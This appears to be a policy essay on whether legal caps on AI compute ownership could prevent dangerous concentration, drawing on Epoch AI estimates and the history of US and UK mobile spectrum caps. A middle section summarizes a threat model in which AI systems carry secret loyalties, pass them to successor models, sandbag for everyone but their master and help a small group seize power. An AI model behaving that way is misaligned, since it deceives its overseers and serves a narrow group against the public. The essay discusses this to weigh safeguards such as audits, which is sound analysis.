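# Caps on compute ownership: can they prevent dangerous concentration without hobbling safety research?

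## What compute is, who holds it, and who has proposed a cap

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips, installed in data centres, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A compute ownership cap would legally limit how much of that capacity one company may own or control, whatever the company does with it. Regulators have set similar limits on the radio spectrum one mobile operator may hold and the number of broadcast stations one owner may run, and US law stops a bank from buying rivals once it holds a certain share of the country's deposits. Supporters of a compute cap fear that a few firms will come to control the compute on which everyone else's AI depends. But a cap could hinder safety research, which relies on the same chips to make AI systems behave as intended, understand them, and test them for dangerous behaviour.

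A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and both building and using it require an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this arithmetic in parallel, as do the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia dominates the GPU market. In training, a developer feeds data to the model and adjusts its numbers to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. Research use covers a developer's experiments along the way, such as small trial models and comparisons of methods.

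Giant training runs use a smaller share of compute than the attention they get might suggest. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can switch many of its chips between uses by changing what runs on them. A cap on a company's chips would therefore limit the compute available for both its products and its safety tests, and the company would decide which to cut.

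Chips differ so much in power that simply counting them is misleading, so compute is usually measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic) that a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the database uses its 16-bit performance instead. The unit measures theoretical peak performance, so two fleets with the same H100e figure may perform quite differently on a particular job. A developer with 1 million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same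 time.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, known as hyperscalers for the size of their data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, with TPUs making up almost 4 million of that. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling is large enough to close the gap.

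A rise of eight percentage points in less than two years is good evidence that ownership is becoming more concentrated. It is weaker evidence about any single firm, since five companies with 14% each would have nearly the same combined share as one very large company and four mid-sized ones. Google's one-quarter share is more useful for anyone drafting a limit on one company.

Ownership, however, is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may own their chips or rent them. Two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimated compute use by five developers in December 2025, and it gives each range below a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

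| Developer | Compute in use (median, H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
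| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is within the margin of error. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips among the lab, cloud customers and other uses.

OpenAI's growth shows that a company can use far more compute than it owns. Epoch AI estimates that the compute OpenAI used grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about a seventeenfold rise. The electrical capacity behind those chips grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. A law that counted only the chips a company owned would have attributed almost all of this growth to the companies that rent chips to OpenAI.

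The five developers together used around 6 million H100e, less than a third of the world stock implied by Google's one-quarter share. Much of the rest is rented to hyperscalers' other customers, or used by Google and Meta to choose advertisements and posts or to put AI summaries into search results. Epoch AI does not rank these uses by size. Some of Google's chips serve Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind, so the same chip can have one company as its owner and another as its user. Any cap therefore needs an attribution rule to determine which holdings count as a firm's own, and the rental contracts between these companies are the hardest cases for that rule.

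The distribution of compute is also changing. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's developer xAI, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the two developers earn more from each chip than anyone else can, and so will outbid other buyers until they control most of the world's usable compute. For this forecast to come true, the two would have to more than triple their combined share, on the estimates for December 2025. But they could do so largely by renting, which a cap on ownership in the narrow sense would not prevent.

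### Caps on training runs, clusters and holdings

People use the phrase "compute cap" for three different limits. One is a limit on training runs, which restricts the total number of operations used to train one model. Lawmakers already use this quantity, but to trigger duties rather than to set a ceiling. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

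A cluster limit restricts the speed of one connected group of chips, measured in operations per second. Biden's order also set a reporting threshold for clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second for machines on a fast shared network in a single data centre. That is about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit peak.

An ownership cap applies to all the compute a firm owns, wherever it is and whatever it is used for. A company with 5 million H100e could hold a quarter of the world's compute and still comply with strict limits on runs and clusters by spreading its chips over a hundred or so sites, each just below the 10²⁰ line, and training no model above 10²⁶ operations. Conversely, a start-up that owns no chips could rent 50,000 H100s and, at ordinary efficiency, pass 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Limits on runs and clusters can control how powerful one model becomes, but they do little to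 prevent one company from becoming too powerful, which is the concern behind a cap on holdings.

Legislators can cap ownership at an absolute amount, such as a number of H100e (a quantity cap), or at a percentage of a stated total (a share cap). A milder option is a screen, which is a level of holdings that triggers closer review but forbids nothing by itself.

### Jensen's proposal

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, suggested both a screen and a possible cap in a September 2026 interview with The Information, a technology news outlet. Bridgewater's profile of him, *Greg Jensen*, lists the interview under 17 September and describes its subject as the risks of concentrated compute and the case for regulating the largest holders like systemically important banks.

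杨 reported in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, a Chinese article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Jensen thinks regulators should supervise any company with more than a certain share of global or US compute, such as 5%. Jensen also thought a ceiling on how much compute a company may hold would be acceptable, and compared it to the position limits in some financial markets.

Jensen's comparisons to bank regulation and position limits lead to different laws. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators listed the banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system. These banks must hold more capital and accept closer supervision, but they may keep growing. Jensen's 5% threshold would likewise identify companies for closer scrutiny without capping their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about five times that share. A position limit, by contrast, caps the number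 of contracts that one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat or crude oil, so that nobody can corner the market. In the United States, federal limits for contracts close to delivery may not exceed a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply, and traders hedging a genuine commercial risk can get an exemption. A compute cap modeled on position limits could therefore be well above 5% and include exemptions.

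Bank supervision and position limits also address different fears. Supervisors watch a large bank because its collapse would hurt other people, while a position limit guards against a holder becoming too successful.

Later coverage is unclear about where the 5% threshold came from. In October, HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) presented it alongside proposals attributed to a recent Bridgewater paper. That paper is probably the 4 August essay by Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea and two colleagues, listed on Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* page. The firm's summary describes the essay as a call for action on societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents, and does not mention compute shares. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* credits the threshold to Jensen. It is safer to attribute the threshold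 to the interview. Neither trade outlet mentions a ceiling, so the evidence for that half of the proposal is one second-hand report in translation, and it would be wrong to call it Bridgewater's settled policy.

杨 quotes Jensen as referring to companies that own more than 5% of compute, while Hedgeweek refers to companies that control it. The difference matters because an ownership test would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a control test might count the chips they rent and so change the supervisor's list.

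Bridgewater has held informal talks with policymakers of both US parties about its wider AI proposals. HedgeCo.Net notes that the firm acknowledges it would be subject to the taxes and rules it recommends. HedgeCo.Net also notes that smoother adoption of AI could benefit the firm's investments.

### Other answers to concentration

Others who worry about the same firms propose different remedies. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, by the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), responds to a manifesto in which Meta's chief executive promised "superintelligence" for everyone. She argues that the promise is worth little while a few companies decide who gets compute. Her first remedy is a set of duties familiar from telephone regulation: to serve customers without discrimination, to connect with rivals' systems and, where necessary, to act as a common carrier, which must accept all customers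 on fair terms. Under such rules a hyperscaler could own half the world's chips, provided it rented them out fairly. This would help start-ups and university laboratories get capacity, but would not reduce the hyperscaler's holdings.

Several proposals would give the public a share of AI companies instead. In *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2026) propose that "systemically important AI firms" pay a new tax in stock. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a public fund with guaranteed board seats at AI companies, which LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends as a way for the public to block harmful decisions. Bridgewater proposes a 35% tax on AI usage to buy shares for citizens, and thinks it could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. These schemes would change who profits and, in Sanders's case, who votes,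 but they would not limit the size of the firms. A public that owned shares in the largest firms would also have some reason to want them to grow.

Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) records another Sanders proposal, a bill he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026 that would immediately halt the construction and expansion of AI data centres. Building could resume when AI was safe and effective, its gains reached workers, and data centres no longer pushed up utility bills or harmed communities and the environment. Because the halt would apply to every builder, it would slow anyone trying to catch up with Google as well as Google itself, and existing shares of compute might stay the same.

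Two further proposals concern the regulator. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that laws written for other industries let a few technology companies dominate cloud services and the other markets on which AI now depends. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, fears that a crash like those of the railroad era would let dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Such an agency could administer a cap, and a wave of distressed sales would test the cap severely. Of all these remedies, only Jensen's ceiling would stop a company from adding chips because it already had too many, and 杨 reports no number for that ceiling.

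## Deciding which danger a cap is meant to prevent

The right level for a compute cap depends on what the cap is for. People worry about three dangers from concentrated compute. A dominant firm could overcharge customers and shut out rivals. It could become so rich and necessary that governments no longer dare to regulate it. Or a few people inside a company or a government could take over a country using AI that nobody else has. A rule that keeps prices fair may do nothing to stop a takeover.

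### High prices and shut-out rivals

The costs of AI favour large suppliers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a huge fixed cost to train a general-purpose model, a smaller one to adapt it to a particular job, and a low cost for each answer. The largest supplier can spread its training cost over the most customers. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so an advantage in one industry carries over to others.

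Even so, they found fierce competition in November 2024. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra see two ways this could end. One is that the market could tip toward a few firms, as it did for many digital platforms, where many loss-making entrants gave way to one or two survivors that charged monopoly prices. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster and so pull further ahead, even though AI models lack the platforms' strong network effects (a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins).

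Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could also end competition. A cloud owner that builds its own models has a reason to disadvantage the rival developers that rent its chips. Korinek and Vipra's example was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, so it depends less on Microsoft.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists compute as one of four chokepoints, along with data, access to models and product distribution. A company well under a compute cap could still shut out rivals through its office software or app store. Corrigan also discusses Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T held back the answering machine and the speakerphone for fear of harming its phone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required it to license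 more than 7,800 patents, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. The settlement kept AT&T out of other industries but did not break up its phone business, and newcomers benefited from access to its inventions.

Splitting a market too finely could also reduce innovation. Corrigan cites research in which competition first raises innovation and then lowers it, as thin profits leave firms less to spend on research. Korinek and Vipra propose merger review, data sharing, easier switching between suppliers and equal access for customers. If market power is the only concern, a hard cap looks like a backstop to those measures.

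### Political influence

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told the US government that concentrated private power threatens liberty and democracy as well as prosperity. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, explains one way this can happen. A company can use its terms of service to decide what research people may do with its models or whose accounts to suspend, and the people affected cannot negotiate. Marciniak thinks the risk is greatest when a service is essential, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can appeal. On this view, a company's size is a danger only as far as it makes people dependent on the company.

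Power could also concentrate through money. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that democratic governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy workers are productive and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI replaced most workers and AI companies supplied most government revenue. The world is a long way from this, since no company yet earns even 1% of global GDP.

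Hadshar also imagines a future in which a US president tries to block a merger that would put 60% of the compute behind American AI in one company. A council that includes AI executives forecasts economic collapse, and the president's proposal fails. A limit that depends on officials' judgement is weakest when the company has already become influential, which is a good reason to write a fixed limit into law early. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* makes a related case for "bright-line" rules, which prohibit conduct in advance instead of relying on antitrust suits after the harm is done.

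A cap on each firm's share of compute would do less to limit influence that firms exercise together. Five companies that each own 15% of compute could all lobby for the same tax break.

### A small group seizing power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, details the most extreme danger, which involves AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Every ruler in history, even a dictator, has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that AI could remove this limit on rulers' power in three ways.

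**Singular loyalty** means that AI systems openly obey one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If designers trained the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A capability gap between AI projects makes this easier to arrange, because a leader with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan how to get such systems deployed and to check whether they would support a coup.

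An AI with a **secret loyalty** serves someone without the knowledge of the institution that uses it. A chief executive whose AI systems have replaced the company's researchers could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems. A capability gap between projects does the most damage here, because outside auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find what the leading project has hidden. The leading project might also become the military's main supplier and the only organisation competent to inspect its own product. If several projects were about equally capable, they could use their AI to monitor one another's systems.

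**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI. They could direct millions of copies to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign. Seizing power may take little force. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Access becomes exclusive when one developer's AI pulls far enough ahead of everyone else's, which could happen quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A developer with a four-month lead could then be about three years ahead of its rivals by that measure.

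These three factors reinforce one another. For instance, openly loyal AI can install secret loyalties, and secretly loyal AI can deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master.

The argument is strongest as a warning about a possible future. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models with aims that stay hidden until a trigger appears, but Forethought describes the present versions as basic and easy to discover. It also thinks the risk would remain serious if several companies were equally capable. Its main recommendations are audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI assistance with coups, and wider sharing of AI capabilities. A compute cap can be inferred from its argument only with further premises.

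### The case for a cap, premise by premise

The full case runs as follows:

1. A larger share of compute gives a company more capable AI.
2. A lead in AI gives its holder power over other people.
3. A cap prevents any one company from getting far ahead in compute.
4. Spreading compute around does not create a worse danger.

There is good evidence that compute drives capability at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits most of the advance there to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. But a lead may not last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the developer with flat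 spending keeps improving, but more slowly.

They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure with no limit, the gap normally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is itself extremely slow, where C is effective training compute. Two models could therefore converge in their success rate on one-hour tasks while the difference in the length of task they can finish keeps growing.

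Modest differences in compute may also matter less than they appear to. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a developer needs roughly 90 times the training compute to halve a model's error rate. By the same relation, if a company used five times its rival's training compute, its model would make only about a fifth fewer errors.

That seriously weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Gaps that close in the long run usually widen first, and a coup needs only a temporary lead. A company with five times the chips can also run about five times as many copies of the same model, which would matter a lot in hacking or weapons research, where each side is trying to beat the other. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about how much AI labour a company commands than about how clever each model is.

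How much power capability brings depends heavily on how fast AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same growth path. If capability doubles every six months, a company with a six-month lead stays twice as capable as its rival, but if the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

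Hadshar takes the danger very seriously but concedes that this acceleration might never come, or might fizzle out and let others catch up. Good AI also does not by itself put anyone in charge of an army or a parliament. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain why courts, regulators and other means of correction fail. The coups argument offers an explanation, since those institutions rely on people who can refuse orders and auditors who can detect tampering. That explanation holds only if AI has replaced many of those people or the leader is far ahead of the auditors.

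A cap would not necessarily hold companies close together. A 20% share cap guarantees at least five holders, but it sets no minimum for the others, so the largest could have 20% and its nearest competitor 4%. A company could also stay under an ownership cap and rent the rest of its compute, as OpenAI's growth shows, though the attribution rule can deal with renting. Even if the largest company were far ahead of each competitor, 80% of compute would still be in other hands, and rivals or a government could pool it against a company that abused its position if they noticed in time.

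One objection to the last premise is that more developers means more chances for something to go wrong. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and that societies may one day have to give up some competition to stay safe. Fogelson and colleagues describe a pessimistic view in which a single misaligned frontier system is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk depends most on the least safe developer.

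A cap's defenders can answer that moving from two large holders to six is very different from giving dangerous AI to everyone. Forethought similarly proposes sharing the riskiest capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and different branches of government, while keeping them from the public. Some spread will happen with or without a cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which would bring today's dangerous capabilities within reach of much smaller developers. This reply can justify a cap that leaves a handful of strong firms, but not one so low that dozens of new developers would have to emerge.

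### What a limit on firms cannot reach

Even if all four premises hold, a cap on companies leaves several routes to concentrated power open.

A company can comply with a cap while two or three people control everything inside it. Forethought expects this kind of concentration to grow as AI replaces the researchers who now need access to the best models. Cutting a company's share of world compute from 25% to 15% would not give its board or staff more control over its chief executive.

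Governments can also combine compute that a cap has kept in separate companies. The United States could merge its leading developers into one national project, or take command of several companies in an emergency, while each company's own holdings stayed within the cap. Forethought advises governments to avoid such centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

Companies can cooperate without merging. Korinek and Vipra list overlapping investments across the industry. In 2024, both Alphabet and Amazon had stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia had stakes in OpenAI and several smaller developers. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. A cap based only on formal ownership of chips would not cover arrangements like these.

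Better algorithms can substitute for extra chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by as much as 61 times in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. That is much larger than the fivefold difference between a company with 25% of the world's compute and one with 5%. However, the paper found that the effect was strongest in smaller, cheaper models and only modest at the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that developers with large compute budgets gain more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. A cap might therefore also narrow the lead that large developers get from algorithms, but slow overall progress.

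Finally, chip suppliers can have enormous power while owning few data centres. Vanderbilt University (2023) put Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at 80 to 95%. Taiwan's TSMC made those chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Google's and Amazon's chips have since given buyers more choice, but a supplier that decides who gets scarce chips first can still shape the whole industry.

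### Matching the limit to the danger

A drafter who wants to prevent several of these dangers will need several rules, because each danger calls for a different measurement. Market power should be measured by the capacity that customers can rent. Political influence depends on the wealth and dependence that come with owning compute. The risk of a takeover depends on how much compute one group can direct, whoever owns it.

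| Danger | Limit that fits best | What the limit should count | What else the law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices and shut-out rivals | A screen that triggers review, with a share cap as a backstop | Capacity available to customers | Merger review and fair access to chips, data and distribution |
| Political influence | A fixed share cap, set before firms reach it | Everything a corporate group owns | Limits on joint lobbying, and a right of appeal for dependent users |
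| Takeover by a group with a large AI lead | A share cap on each developer | All compute the developer can direct, owned or rented | Audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful AI |
| Takeover from inside one compliant firm, or by a government commanding several | No compute cap is enough | Who can give orders to the AI | Divided control, independent oversight and several suppliers of military AI |

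## What happened with spectrum caps

Mobile phone networks run on radio spectrum, the frequencies that a government licenses for wireless use. Operators measure their holdings in megahertz (MHz), and one with more megahertz in a city can carry more calls and data there. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a hard cap on those holdings from 1994 to 2002 and then switched to a screen. Because the same agency ran both systems, the American record allows an unusually direct comparison of the two.

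### The 45 MHz cap

In 1994 most Americans could choose between only two mobile operators, and the FCC was about to license enough new frequencies for several more. It barred any operator from holding more than 45 MHz in one area. The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999) sets out the reasoning. An operator with too much spectrum could shut out efficient rivals, raise prices, or hold back capacity to keep service scarce. With a single limit, companies would also know in advance which deals were likely to pass.

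According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2001), the cap applied to 180 MHz of spectrum. Each operator could hold up to a quarter of it, which left room for at least four operators. Under the attribution rule, anyone with a stake of 20% or more in an operator counted as holding its spectrum, although the threshold was 40% for small businesses and rural telephone companies. If a company managed another operator's network and influenced its prices or services, the FCC counted that operator's spectrum as the manager's too. Loans did not count, and options to buy shares counted only once the holder exercised them.

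Competition grew quickly under the cap. By the end of 2000, three-quarters of Americans lived in a county with five or more mobile operators. Mobile phone prices fell 12.3% that year, while consumer prices as a whole rose 3.4%. This was mainly due to the new licences, since no new operator could have entered the market without them. The cap helped by stopping the two incumbents in each area from buying too many of them.

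### Why the FCC gave it up

The cap's success became the argument for abolishing it. A 1996 law required the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and to repeal or change any that competition had made unnecessary. In November 2001, the commission raised the limit to 55 MHz everywhere (rural areas had been at 55 since 1999) and decided to abolish the cap on 1 January 2003 (FCC 2001, news release).

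The full decision, the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), argued that a fixed limit would sometimes block mergers that were good for the public, while case-by-case review could consider each market. The FCC did not think the cap had done much damage. It found only four cases of an operator at the limit in the 50 largest metropolitan areas, and only seven in 80 rural areas. It also thought an operator needed less than 45 MHz to reach an efficient size. But it worried that demand for data might soon outgrow the limit in the densest cities.

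Michael Copps, the only commissioner to vote against repeal, argued against it from the same facts. If almost no carriers had reached the cap, waivers or a higher cap would have dealt with the few crowded cities. In *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps (2001) said that for some supporters, the repeal was "more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else." Three of the largest carriers did have a direct interest in repeal. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were all at 45 MHz in several markets and welcomed the vote.

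The FCC admitted that ending the cap meant giving up a useful tool for reviewing licence transfers. In the year to August 2001, its staff had decided on transfers of about 1,305 licences that the cap covered, the great majority within 90 days. Without the cap, the FCC had no guidelines or precedents for judging a deal, so it kept the 55 MHz limit for another 14 months while it prepared guidelines.

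### Six national operators become three

The first merger between national operators came less than two years after the cap ended. Cingular's $41 billion purchase of AT&T Wireless created the largest mobile operator in the country (Associated Press, *FCC clears Cingular acquisition of AT&T Wireless with conditions*, 2004). The FCC required sales or ownership changes in 22 local markets, according to RCR Wireless' *A New No. 1*. An FCC release shows that the merged company could keep up to 65 MHz in Detroit and 70 MHz in Dallas, both well above the old cap.

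In 2003, the six national operators had 79% of US subscribers. Ten years later, four national operators had 97%, according to the Federal Register (2014) summary of an FCC order. By then, the combined share of Verizon and AT&T had risen from 51% in 2004 to 68%.

Abolishing the cap explains only part of this. The cap was local, so it never stopped an operator in Boston from buying one in Denver, and companies assembled national networks while it was in force. It did prevent mergers between operators with large holdings in the same city, and Cingular and AT&T Wireless overlapped in many cities.

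By 2014 the FCC was worried again, this time about low-band spectrum, the frequencies below 1 gigahertz. These signals travel farther and pass through walls better than higher frequencies. Verizon and AT&T together held more than 90% of the original cellular band and about 72% of the neighbouring 700 MHz band. The FCC kept its general screen, which an operator triggers by holding about a third of the usable spectrum in an area, and added a second for low-band holdings. It also reserved up to 30 MHz in each area for bidders with little low-band spectrum in an upcoming 600 MHz auction, and restricted resale of the licences for six years. T-Mobile and the satellite television company DISH were the largest buyers in that auction, which ended in 2017.

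T-Mobile's merger with Sprint in 2020 then cut the number of national operators to three. As part of the settlement, DISH bought the Boost Mobile brand and promised to build a fourth national network.

### AT&T's purchase from EchoStar

That fourth network did not last. DISH's parent company, EchoStar, missed interest payments in 2025 and agreed to sell AT&T all its licences in the 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz bands. The licences cover areas where about 99% of Americans live. An FCC bureau approved the sale on 12 May 2026. Its order, *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), shows what a screen does when a very large deal triggers it.

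The sale took AT&T past the general screen in only ten markets, home to less than 1% of the population, but past the low-band screen in 354 markets, home to about 65%. In those 354 markets AT&T would hold 37% of low-band spectrum on average, and its largest holding would be 110 of 204 MHz. AT&T already exceeded the low-band screen in 29 of them before the sale, so there the benefits had to clearly outweigh the harms.

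The FCC approved all of the transfers. It wrote in its order that its screens "are not a hard cap". Staff checked how much spectrum AT&T's rivals held in each market, how well their networks covered it and how many customers they had. Verizon and T-Mobile were strong almost everywhere, so the FCC judged the risk to competition low. It gave little weight to the loss of EchoStar as a possible fourth network, because EchoStar had only about 1.2% of US mobile connections and served most of its customers over other companies' networks.

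That judgement is reasonable about EchoStar as it stood in 2026. But each review starts from the market that previous mergers have left. The FCC compared three national operators before the sale with the same three after it, found little change, and did not test whether three was too few.

For four years after the 2022 auction, a hard limit prevented anyone from holding more than 40 MHz of the 3.45 GHz band in any area. AT&T applied for a waiver in September 2025, but the limit expired on 4 January 2026 and the FCC dismissed the request as moot. AT&T will now hold all 100 MHz of the band in some places.

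| Rule | Limit (MHz) | Spectrum covered (MHz) | Limit as a share | If an operator goes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, 1994 | 45 | 180 | 25% | Forbidden without a waiver |
| Cap, late 2001 to end of 2002 | 55 | 180 | 31% | Forbidden without a waiver |
| General screen, 2026 | 385 | 1,123 | 34% | Closer review |
| Low-band screen, 2026 | 68 | 204 | 33% | Closer review, with a harder test for buyers already over |

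As a share of spectrum, the limit rose only from a quarter to a third. The larger change is in the last column.

### Britain's auction caps

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has kept hard caps but applies them only at auctions. Before its 2018 auction, it ruled that no bidder could end up holding more than 340 MHz, or 37% of the mobile spectrum Ofcom expected to be usable by 2020. A second cap limited each company to 255 MHz of immediately usable spectrum. BT, which owned the operator EE, was already at that level, so it could not bid for the 2.3 GHz band. O2, which had the least spectrum of the four national operators, bought the whole band for about £206 million.

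BT sued because it thought the rules were too strict, and Three, the smallest operator, sued because it wanted an overall cap of 30%. The High Court rejected both claims in December 2017, and the auction went ahead the following spring. Ofcom used the 37% cap again in 2021, when it came to 416 MHz because the total amount of spectrum was larger.

An auction cap is easy to enforce because the regulator can refuse any bid that would exceed it. The cap also never forces anyone to sell spectrum, but it has no effect between auctions. When Vodafone and Three combined in 2025, leaving Britain with three national networks, the decision to allow the merger rested on ordinary merger review.

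### Did concentration hurt customers?

Neither country ran an experiment, so the evidence comes from comparing markets that differ in concentration. Researchers usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each company's percentage market share and adds up the results. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and one split equally among three scores 3,333.

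*Spectrum Concentration and Performance of the U.S. Wireless Industry* (Woroch, 2020) is the study most damaging to the case for caps. It compares 697 local US markets in 2012 and 2013, using the share of adults with a mobile subscription as a sign of how well customers were served. After adjusting for income, population density and other differences, Woroch found that a market scoring 100 points higher on spectrum concentration had a subscription rate almost one percentage point higher. Subscription rates stopped rising with concentration at a score of 2,614, but 682 of the markets were below that. Concentration in low-band spectrum, the FCC's main concern in 2014, had no clear effect.

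Woroch's explanation is that larger spectrum holdings improve networks. Operators with more spectrum generally offered faster, more reliable service and wider 4G coverage, which attracted more customers.

This mechanism is plausible, but data from many markets at a single time cannot show that concentration caused the higher subscription rates. An operator might buy extra spectrum where it already expects demand to grow. Hilly or remote places might have both fewer operators and fewer subscribers, which would distort the comparison in the other direction. The usual remedy is to find something that changes spectrum holdings but doesn't otherwise affect subscriptions. Woroch looked for one but found none, and says explicitly that the main results do not establish cause.

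The results of his second method are also hard to reconcile with those of the first. It sorts the markets into three equal groups by concentration and estimates how subscriptions would differ if a market moved from one group to another. Estimated subscriptions were highest in the middle group and lower, by a statistically significant amount, in the most concentrated group. If that is right, concentration stops helping in far more than 15 markets.

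The design also misses the harm that regulators fear most, a nationwide price increase. American operators set their prices nationally, so if mergers raised prices, customers in Detroit and rural Montana would pay the same increase, and comparing the two places would not reveal it.

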